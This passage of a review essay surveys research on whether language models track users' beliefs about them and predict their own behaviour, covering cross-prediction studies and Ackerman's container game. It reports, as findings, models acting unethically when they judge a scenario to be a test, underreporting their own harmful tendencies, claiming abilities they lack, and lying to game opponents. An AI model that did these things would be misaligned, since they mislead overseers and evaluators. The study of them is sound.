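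This could mean that assistants pick up on what users believe about them. A simpler explanation is that simulated users often treated an assistant as having a mind by asking what it thought, and the natural reply begins with "I think". An assistant can reply this way without estimating what the user believes. Yan and colleagues also point out that they measured only what each side wrote, and that people can write as if an assistant has a mind without believing it.

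In another part of the study, users held something closer to a mistaken belief about the assistant. In some conversations, the researchers gave the assistant five facts about the user without telling the user. By the second exchange, users asked how the assistant knew such details in 12.8 per cent of messages, compared with 1.2 per cent when it had no such facts. These users evidently did not expect it to know. But the assistant had no reason to anticipate their surprise, because the researchers had told it that the facts came from earlier sessions. Its failure to explain how it knew them is therefore not evidence that it cannot track a user's beliefs. Giving the assistant some sign that the user did not expect it to know these facts would test that ability.

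An assistant may correct a user's mistake without tracking what the user believes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that models often fact-check a false claim without acknowledging that the user believes it. That work concerns beliefs about the world, but the same could happen with beliefs about the model. If a user says "you can't open my calendar" and the assistant replies that it can, it may be correcting the sentence without representing the user's belief.

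Records of real conversations also leave it unclear whether models track what users believe about them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched such records for signs that programmers misunderstood their assistant's abilities, and found that users were often unclear about whether it could browse the web, run code or remember previous sessions. The researchers could not observe how users' beliefs changed, and they found it hard to classify whether an assistant had upheld or refuted a misconception. Assistants may sometimes cause the misconceptions themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for messages in which an assistant claims abilities it lacks, such as access to private data. An assistant that misjudges its own abilities cannot reliably notice users' misconceptions about them.

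*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay, argues that training pushes models to represent users' expectations. It cites work by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved unethically in scenarios it had recognised as artificial. The essay suggests that Gemini did this when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or simulation in which bad behaviour was expected, and refrained when it suspected a trap. This is plausible, but the evidence depends on how another model classified Gemini's remarks about its situation. The analysis did not compare what Gemini thought the testers believed with what they actually believed. Gemini could also have learned general ideas about AI tests from its training data, without working out anything about these particular testers.

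### A user who does not fit the stereotype

None of these studies checked whether models could give the same answers by relying on a stereotype of AI systems, but such a test would not be hard to design. Suppose most users assume that an assistant remembers what they told it last week. Dana told her assistant which version of Python her project uses, but she has since switched off its memory, and the assistant can see that setting. It has also just found the version in a project file that Dana does not realise it has opened, so she wrongly thinks it does not know the version.

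The table adds three variations, each with the question of whether Dana thinks the assistant knows the version. The last two columns show the answers a model would give if it relied only on the stereotype or only on its own knowledge.

| Situation | Does the assistant know? | Does Dana think it knows? | Stereotype | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is on and working | yes | yes | yes | yes |
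| Memory is on, but a fault has erased it | no | yes | yes | no |
| Memory is off, but the assistant has read the file | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Memory is off, and there is no file | no | no | yes | no |

Each of these rules gives the right answer in two of the four situations, and only a model that keeps track of Dana's evidence gets all four right. The researchers could also check whether the assistant adjusts what it tells Dana. It should say where it found the version if it has read the file, and say that it no longer has the information if a fault has erased its memory.

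A perfect score would rule out the stereotype as an explanation, but another model could do just as well by reading the same settings, files and messages. To test whether the assistant uses its own state, the researchers would have to remove from the record the fact that determines whether a person's belief about it is correct. For example, Dana might say she thinks the assistant has never heard of a certain function in a programming library. Her belief is in the record, but whether she is right depends on what the assistant learned in training.

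The researchers could ask the assistant about many such functions in separate conversations to find out which ones it knows. They would then check whether it contradicts users like Dana only when those users are wrong, and ask a second model to judge the same cases from the same messages. The functions should include many that only one of the two models knows. Otherwise, the second model could succeed by assuming that the assistant knows the same functions it does. If the assistant were still more accurate than the second model, it would probably be using information about itself that the second model lacks.

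## Can models predict themselves better than an outsider can?

An accurate self-prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge on its own. A model that says it would refuse to help with a burglary is probably right, but it could say so just because most assistants would refuse. Researchers therefore compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it, called cross-prediction. If the model does better than an equally informed outsider, they take that as possible evidence of privileged access. The results so far conflict, largely because studies differ widely in what they ask models to predict and which outsiders they use for comparison.

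### The original comparison

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) introduced this test. The researchers asked a model to predict a property of its response to a prompt it had not yet answered. For example, they might ask for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical question and simply answering the prompt. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

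Before fine-tuning (further training), the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They used six sets of prompts for training and six others for testing, but asked about the same properties in both. For example, a model might practise predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on predicting the second character of the next animal it would add to a list.

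For comparison, the researchers trained an outsider model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model's predictions about itself depended only on those examples, the outsider should predict its behaviour about as accurately, and a more capable outsider should do better. The table shows accuracy on the held-out prompts.

| Model being predicted | Its accuracy about itself | Outsider | Outsider's accuracy |
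|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain the lead. More data would probably not have closed it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had a lead of only 0.8 points.

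The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their responses, although the training examples gave only the most likely response, without its probability. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should then predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. On a question of this kind, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the outsider's error was 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

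Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o itself, but it changed how the model responded to other prompts. Where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour only 35.4 per cent of the time, but matched the old behaviour even less often, at 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

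The method failed when the response was long. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, in which it starts to compute its response internally and then works out the property it needs. A model can do this in a single pass through its layers for a one-word completion, but not for a review, because each word depends on the words before it. The researchers did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits the pattern of failures.

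Models were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. The training did not consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge, apart from one task that closely resembled the training.

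### How different should the outsider be?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a model could predict itself better than an outsider can without any special access to itself, because it is always more similar to itself than to any other model. If it answers questions about itself using habits it shares with similar models, its answers will fit its own behaviour better than they fit a very different model's, but they will fit a nearly identical model's behaviour just as well. A fair test therefore needs outsiders that closely resemble the model.

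Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. None was trained in self-prediction. In one experiment, they used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured how much more probability a model gave to one sentence than the other, then asked the model in words which was better. If the model had privileged access, its verbal judgments should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a near twin.

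Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. A model's judgments did not fit its own probabilities significantly better than those of a near twin, and the correlation was only 0.03 lower for an unrelated model. When the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's judgments fitted its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result for ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

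However, the adjustment for similarity could hide real self-knowledge. Let *s* be the correlation between the probabilities of models A and B. If A could read its own probabilities perfectly, its verbal judgments would match them, so the correlation between A's judgments and B's probabilities would also be *s*. When B is the same model as A, both correlations would be 1, and the analysis would find no effect of being the same model beyond similarity, even though A's self-knowledge was perfect.

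The low correlations are therefore better evidence for Song and colleagues' conclusion. Even within a single model, verbal judgments and probabilities never correlated above 0.25. Across pairs of models, the correlation rose by only 0.10 for each unit of *s*, whereas it would rise by 1 if each model's judgments perfectly reflected its own probabilities. These models evidently made little use of their own probabilities when answering questions about grammar.

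This doesn't show that similarity explains the lead in the earlier study. Song and colleagues did not repeat that study's training, which they suggest may be one reason the results differ. They also accept that larger closed models might succeed.

The two studies also set different standards. A model that correctly predicts its own response by simulating it passes Binder and colleagues' test, because a distant outsider can't use that method. A near twin could predict the model's response almost as well by simulating the twin's own response. If Dana thinks her assistant considers a chess opening unsound, the assistant can check this by simulating its own answer, even if a near twin could check it too. The twin's success would matter to anyone who claims that the assistant has a special faculty for observing itself.

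Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, shows why the comparison is needed. A high temperature makes text look more erratic, so a model could report its temperature correctly by judging its text rather than by reading its own configuration. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites later work by Song and others in which models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that models' temperature reports depend on surface cues that anyone could use.

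### Evidence from explanations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models could learn to describe what happens inside them. In one task, a model predicted how an output would change if some activations were replaced with those from another sentence. In another, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The model predicted whether the answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. The table shows how often each model got the whole prediction right.

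| Model predicting Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Self-simulation could explain Qwen's 25-point lead on hints. Qwen can work out what it would say without the hint by answering the question itself, and the answer is only a single letter. Llama has to guess which questions Qwen would get wrong. Without training, Qwen almost never predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, so it either could not simulate itself or did not.

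A third task provides some support for Song and colleagues' argument. The researchers gave models a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations and asked what it represented, such as the names of cities. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 for describing its own activations, but two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of the smaller model.

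All of these models received the activations they had to describe, so the outsiders had the same information but were less able to interpret it because it was in another model's format. This gives a model an advantage in explaining itself, and Li and colleagues found that it also speeds up learning. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score, while Qwen reached 35 per cent. But similar models share this advantage. The other two tasks compared only Qwen and Llama, so a close relative of Qwen might have matched it there too.

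Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations that models give without special training. In one of their tasks, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. If *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

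(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations provided between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more helpful in all five families, by 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 and 4.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5, with the other three in between. These differences are small, as an outsider's explanation gave 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of a model's own. If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, a lead of three points on this scale adds less than one percentage point to its accuracy.

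Some of the lead may come from written reasoning. Four of the five families can reason before they answer, so a model may have based its explanation on reasoning that the outsider never saw. Gemma 3 does not produce such reasoning, and its lead was the smallest, though still statistically reliable. Differences between families could also account for the lead. Two models can agree about one patient for different reasons, in which case the outsider's explanation would describe criteria that the first model does not use. Mayne and colleagues did not compare a model's explanations with those of closely related models.

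Even a model's explanation of its own answer can be badly wrong. Between 5 and 15 per cent of these explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car continue straight and kill four men because it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve with the genders swapped.

### Two studies that found no advantage

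In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models on unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about what a short piece of code would do. The names of two parameters had apparently misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

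The researchers used thousands of experiments like this to train models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from 23,944 examples about itself and the same number about the other. On new cases, neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Training improved their predictions to roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that saw the same transcripts without this training. The models evidently learned facts about the target that helped an outsider predict it as well as the target could predict itself.

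The same two models showed a 25-point difference when predicting the effect of hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that with such varied cases a model needs more data to learn how the target generally behaves before any special access could help. Another possible explanation, consistent with the earlier failure on long responses, is that this task requires more simulation. Qwen only has to simulate one letter to predict the effect of a hint. To predict whether renaming a parameter will prevent a mistake, a model may have to simulate two long responses and compare how often the mistake occurs in each.

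Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict broader tendencies, such as how often they would give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. The study used nine sets of tests and 12 model configurations from six companies. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. The model then had to predict these rates. The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model did well if it could tell which subjects made it more likely to give in.

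The table shows average correlations. In the last column, other models answered questions about themselves, except in the middle row, where an outside analyst studied the target model's record.

| Information provided | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Outsiders' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's past behaviour | 0.19 | not reported | 0.28 |
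| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models made better predictions when they had more information. But even when given the exact questions, a model predicted no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general.

There are two reasons to give the outsiders' lead less weight. The 0.35 figure averages the answers of several models, which cancels some of their individual errors. The analyst that scored 0.28 was Claude Sonnet 4, which may simply have been better at reading records than the smaller models in the study. But two fairer comparisons also found almost no self-knowledge. In one, models did no better with their own records than with another model's. In the other, models saw the exact questions, and their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

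The models may have failed on some tests because they had little distinctive behaviour to predict, but this does not explain all their failures. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in which subjects a model finds hard is specific to that model, so self-knowledge could hardly help there. On some tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, the figure was as high as 97 per cent, so self-knowledge could have helped much more. However, the models saw only the start of a long interaction in those tests and would have had to anticipate the rest.

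However, predictions based on the exact questions still had a small correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour after the researchers accounted for how other models behaved on average. This could reflect some self-knowledge, or a better understanding of the questions that the average did not capture.

Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. A model might know its tendencies and deliberately underreport them, but training that discourages admissions of bad behaviour could produce the same bias without any such knowledge.

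### Why the results differ

The table compares the six main studies. The leads are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Trained for the task? | Lead over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short response | Yes | 13 to 17 points between Llama and GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | Its preference between sentences or words | No | None |
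| Li and colleagues | Its answer without a hint | Yes | 25 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its reasons for a judgment | No | 2 to 4 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of an edit on varied responses | Yes | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in a certain way | No, in the main tests | Almost none |

The largest leads appear when a model has been trained and the relevant response is short enough to simulate, but neither condition guarantees a lead. Training improved models' predictions about prompt edits but gave them no lead over outsiders with the same training. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to "Are you sure?", even though the prediction is a simple yes or no. However, Llama would have to work out both its first answer and its reply to the challenge to simulate that exchange.

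Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation for their own results. When a model answers a single prompt, it computes something about its response that training could teach it to report. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. To report that rate, the model would have to run those conversations, look up a record of them or learn the rate as a fact. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own records, the models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the benefit did not transfer broadly. For example, training on single prompts did not help a model predict its general tendencies.

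Training a model to describe its behaviour may also change that behaviour, making the new description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar observed this in their experiments. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it. The copy's explanations are useful to researchers, but the copy is no longer quite the model it describes.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that a model's descriptions of itself can sometimes keep up with changes in its behaviour. The researchers updated the model's training examples at every step so that a chosen share agreed with its current behaviour and the rest gave a random alternative. When at least 70 per cent agreed, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60 per cent or less, they fitted neither. A model may therefore learn to connect its explanations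 to its behaviour from imperfect examples, provided that most of them are right about what it does now.

These findings matter most for models trained to report on themselves. Most people use assistants with no known training of this kind, so the weak results for untrained models are a better guide to what those assistants can do.

### Measuring self-knowledge through choices

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' choices instead of asking the models to describe themselves. He borrowed this approach from research on animals, whose choices can reveal confidence that they cannot report.

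In his Delegate Game, a model sees a question and decides whether to answer it or pass it to a teammate. A model that knows its own limits should answer the questions it would get right and pass on those it would get wrong. The game resembles the implicit tasks in the human studies, where experimenters inferred people's uncertainty from their behaviour.

In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that it has already answered a question incorrectly, but it cannot see its earlier answer. If it can work out what it would have said, it should choose something else. The game tests self-prediction without asking the model to state a prediction. A model that became more random after being told it was wrong would also avoid many of its old answers, so researchers have to compare the result with how often the model would change its answer anyway.

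Ackerman found evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, though he describes the abilities as limited and dependent on context. The probabilities the models gave to possible answers also suggested that they had a usable internal signal of confidence.

In the delegation game, a model could do well by noticing that a question is obscure, which an outsider could also notice. The results would show privileged access only if a second model did worse when making the same decisions on the first model's behalf. Good delegation also may not carry over to other settings, and models have failed to recognise their own ignorance in a container game described in the next section. Judging a question's difficulty helps less in the Second Chance Game, because the model has to identify a particular answer. But different models often make the same mistakes, so an outsider might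 guess that answer too.

### Detecting a change from the inside

Concept injection gives a model information that is not in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey added an activation pattern for writing in capital letters while a model processed a simple query. The model then had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Models sometimes succeeded. A reader of the same prompt could not have known about the injection, so this tests privileged access more directly than comparing two models' predictions does.

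A model may name an injected concept correctly without having recognised it. Injecting the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread, whether or not it has noticed anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises this objection to evidence that models recognise which concept has been injected. The paper argues that models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. If so, a model could notice that something had changed but would have to guess what.

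Singh and colleagues raise a broader objection, arguing that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states. When a model completes "Near the summits of Mount", its answer depends on those states, but nobody would call the completion introspection. Their definition therefore also requires the model to represent its own processing.

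Self-simulation need not include such a representation. A model could compute "Fuji" and report its second letter, "u", without representing that it was predicting itself. Singh and colleagues think that telling introspection from ordinary computation will ultimately require both evidence about the model's internal organization and tests on which the two lead to different answers.

The stricter standard may not matter for tracking what users believe about an assistant. To check Dana's belief about the chess opening, the assistant only has to simulate its own answer and keep it separate from what she thinks.

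### What each measure captures

The tests of short responses measure a model's access to a particular answer before it gives that answer. This kind of self-knowledge has the best evidence, at least after training, and the assistant would need it to check Dana's belief about the opening. The explanation studies are less direct. They measure how much information a model can provide about its reasons or internal processing, and closely related models may be able to provide much of the same information.

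Predicting general tendencies is a different ability. If Dana believes that the assistant never gives in when challenged, the assistant can't tell whether she is right by simulating one answer. It needs a record of how it behaves across many conversations. At present, its statement about itself is likely to be a prediction about AI assistants in general that understates harmful behaviour.

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can use its confidence, while the Second Chance Game tests whether it can anticipate a particular answer. Concept injection measures sensitivity to an unusual internal change. The assistant could not learn from that sensitivity which opening it prefers, how often it gives in or whether it knows the answer to Dana's next question.

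## Do models that read others well also know their own state?

Few studies have tested the same models on both abilities. Ackerman (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, using a text game in which a model has to notice gaps in its own knowledge and in its teammate's. When they had to answer immediately, recent models often noticed the teammate's gaps but rarely their own. The game tests first-order beliefs and awareness of one's own ignorance, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models that reason well about second-order beliefs are also good at self-prediction.

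### The container game

The model plays A, whose teammate is B and whose opponents are C and D. The players start in a room with an empty bag, box and basket, each of which can hold one object. They can't see into the containers, but anyone in the room knows what goes in and what comes out. A player outside knows only who enters and leaves. The model reads an account of what A perceives, so the account leaves out anything that moves while A is outside. The instructions explain this.

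The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of which container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model chooses one of three actions:

- Ask any player what is in a container, which costs half a point.
- Tell any player what is in a container, truthfully or not, which also costs half a point.
- Pass, which is free.

In one self scenario, C puts an apple in the box and A leaves the room. A will have to say what is in the box, but the others still in the room may have replaced the apple, so the correct action is to ask B. The team gains one point for the right answer and loses half a point for asking.

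In one teammate scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a stapler in the bag. When B has to say what is in the bag, B will say "apple" and earn nothing without help, so A should give up half a point to tell B about the stapler.

Each task also has scenarios where the model should pass because the player who must answer is still in the room at the end. Ackerman balanced the scoring so that a model that always passed would get 50 per cent. He added a task in which B is always outside and may have an outdated belief, and another in which the model should help its teammate but not its opponents.

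Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, with ten versions of each. Ten people, recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, saw one version of each scenario. He suspects they were more intelligent and attentive than average, but thinks this mainly helped them learn the rules and get through so many scenarios.

To check whether models had seen the game in training, Ackerman searched for 12 of its distinctive phrases in four public collections of training text totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens. Six never appeared, and the most common of the others, "In the action phase", appeared about 630 times. By comparison, the everyday phrase "leaves the room" appeared more than 300,000 times. Models had therefore probably not seen the game itself, although its false-belief plot would be familiar. The search couldn't cover the training data of closed models.

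### Results with and without thinking

The human participants did well on every task. When the models answered without reasoning first, the newest ones matched or beat the humans at judging what a teammate knew. But no model scored much above 50 per cent on the self task, and newer models did no better on it than older ones. Seven of the more capable models averaged 53 per cent on the self task and 89 per cent on the teammate task.

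Ackerman also writes that models from before mid-2025 failed every task when run without thinking. This is too strong, because GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 90 per cent on the teammate task in his own results.

When they could reason before answering, even older models judged well what others knew, and several recent ones matched people on the self task. In the scenario with the apple in the box, GPT-5 passed when it had to answer at once. When it could reason first, it noted that the other players had stayed in the room and could have moved things, and it asked B.

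The models' written reasoning gives some clues about why they succeed or fail. Models that called themselves "I" tended to do better on the self task than those that wrote "you", but models that used "I" very heavily often just kept insisting that they knew the answer. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 quoted the rule that events outside A's view would not be described, then decided that nothing had changed because the story described no change.

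### Asking in words and listing what everyone knows

Ackerman ran two controls to find out what makes the self task hard. In one, the models read the same stories but answered a question instead of choosing an action. The table shows the average for six of the seven capable models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not keep to one-word answers.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Do you know for certain what the container holds now? | 61.5% |
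| Does B know for certain what the container holds now? | 95.0% |
| What does B, who has a false belief, think it holds? | 99.7% |

The models could answer the classic false-belief question almost perfectly and still claim to know things that A could not know, so their difficulty went beyond choosing the right action.

The other control replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and the model again chose an action. Average accuracy on the self task rose from 53.2 to 91.9 per cent.

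| Model, without thinking | Teammate task, story | Self task, story | Self task, list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98.3 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 43.3 |

Ackerman concludes that with the list, the models no longer have to infer what each player knows, and most of these models can then choose the right action. Six of the seven weakest models he tested did not consistently improve with the list, so it does not simply state the answer.

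When asked in words, however, the weakest models were right about A's knowledge 73.8 per cent of the time, more often than the capable models. This is hard to explain if recognising one's own ignorance is just the hardest of these tasks, because the capable models should then do better at it.

### Are the self and teammate tasks comparable?

In the teammate scenario, the story describes the change that B missed, so the model only has to connect it with B's absence. In the self scenario, the story describes no change, and the model has to infer that one was possible. Readers usually assume that a story mentions whatever matters, and DeepSeek-R1 made the same assumption. Models might therefore fail the self task because they ignore events that the story leaves out, regardless of whether they or someone else missed them.

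The payoffs differ too. If *p* is the probability that the apple is still in the box, passing earns *p* points on average and asking B earns half a point, so asking is better only if *p* is below one half. A model that thinks the apple is probably still there should pass, even if it knows it can't be sure. The teammate scenario doesn't require this estimate, because A knows that B is wrong. The question in words avoids this problem by asking about certainty, and the models still did badly on it, so the payoffs are unlikely to be the main cause.

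Neither control makes the two tasks match. The questions in words use the same stories, so the text still includes the change B missed but not the one A missed. The list includes the reminder "Things can happen while you are out of the room", but no similar line about B. That reminder supplies the inference the self task requires, so it may account for much of the improvement.

But the mismatch can't fully explain the gap. When B was always outside, GPT-5.2-chat scored 98 per cent, while the other six capable models scored between 53 and 63. Models without thinking tended to tell B what was in the container even when B already had the right belief. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, paid to tell B about an orange that B had seen go into the bag. Most of these models evidently treated B's absence as a reason to tell, even when no change was described, but did not treat A's absence as a reason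 to ask.

This also makes the teammate scores less impressive. A model that tells B whenever B is outside would score 100 per cent on the teammate task and 50 per cent on the task in which B is always outside. Six of the seven models roughly fit this pattern. They could say what B believed when asked, but seem to have made little use of that information when choosing an action.

Ackerman's load tests suggest that models without thinking tracked something about what the players knew. Adding events that left everyone's knowledge unchanged had small, inconsistent effects. The models became less accurate when more of the events changed what players knew or believed, even though the total number of events stayed the same. However, a model that only tracked who was in the room could show the same effect if some of the extra changes came from players entering and leaving.

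When models think before answering, extra changes in knowledge also hurt performance on the tasks about others, but not on the self task. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that models solve the self task without tracking mental states as the story unfolds. They may not need to, because A's position at the end of the story usually settles whether A should ask.

Two small changes would make the comparison fairer. Ackerman could ask whether B knows for certain what is in the container when B is outside, other players are still inside and the story describes no change. If models said that B did not know but that A did in the same position, the mismatch could not explain the gap. He could also replace the model with someone called Ana in the self story and ask the model to advise her. If it still recommended passing, its difficulty would be with reasoning about unreported events rather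 than about itself.

The self in this task is only an assigned player, as in the bomb game that Li, Chong and colleagues ran in 2023, so the task can't show whether a model has privileged access to its own state. In the Delegate Game from Ackerman's 2025 paper, by contrast, a model had to judge whether it could answer a question from its own knowledge.

The self task is sometimes easier. In the bomb game, GPT-4 was better at saying what its own player knew than what a teammate knew.

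### What the missing correlation means

Ackerman also compared scores across models. When models answered without thinking, those that did well on one task about others generally did well on the rest, but scores on the self task did not correlate with scores on any of these tasks. A correlation can only appear if models differ in both abilities, so the lack of one doesn't necessarily mean the abilities are independent.

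The capable models barely differed on the self task. Five of the seven scored exactly 50 per cent, the score a model gets by passing every time. A correlation can't show whether models that read others better are also better at recognising their own ignorance if almost none of them can recognise it.

Random error makes a relationship even harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between two abilities is *r*, and a share *R*₁ of the variation in one score and *R*₂ in the other reflects real differences between models. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

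*r* × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

If the true correlation *r* is 0.8, but only 5 per cent of the variation in self-task scores and 90 per cent of the variation in teammate scores reflects real differences between models rather than noise, the expected observed correlation is 0.17. The 22 models in Ackerman's tests without thinking are too few to distinguish that from zero.

The weaker models differed more on the self task, with scores from 15 to 59 per cent. A model can score well below 50 per cent only if it chooses actions that are wrong in both versions of the task, such as telling someone something when it should ask or pass. Much of this variation therefore probably reflects how well the models could play the game at all.

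The correlation between scores on the self and teammate tasks depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. Ackerman gives individual scores for the seven capable models and the seven weakest available ones. Across all 14, the correlation is about 0.5, because the weak models tend to do worse on both tasks. Within each group of seven, it is slightly negative. None of these figures is a good estimate for models in general, since the 14 come from the two ends of the range of ability.

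In Ackerman's data, a model can be good at telling what a teammate knows and still almost never recognise its own ignorance. The first ability is therefore not enough for the second, but the data do not show that the two develop independently.

When models use thinking, the self task is less clearly separate from the other tasks in Ackerman's correlations. More models succeed at it, so there are more real differences between models to compare. But more capable models also tend to do better on every task, so researchers would have to control for general capability, for example with a partial correlation, before concluding that the tasks share a specific ability.

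### Lying to an opponent

Some scenarios reward deception. Suppose C watches A put an apple in the bag, then leaves, and will have to say what is in the bag. C will probably answer correctly and earn a point for the other team. If A spends half a point to tell C that the bag contains a brick, and C believes it, the other team gets nothing. If C already has a false belief about what is in the bag, A should pass and keep the half point.

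In the apple scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat passed when it had to answer immediately, but told C about a brick when it could write out its reasoning. Models with thinking enabled generally lied more often and were better at judging when a lie would help. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman suggests may be due to character training.

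Second-order belief could matter here, because C's reaction should depend on what C thinks A is trying to do. If C is an opponent and remembers that A is on the other team, C has good reason to ignore A's message. But in these scenarios Ackerman counted a lie as correct whenever C believed the truth, so a model could get a perfect score without considering whether C would trust the message.

### Reconstructing an earlier mistake

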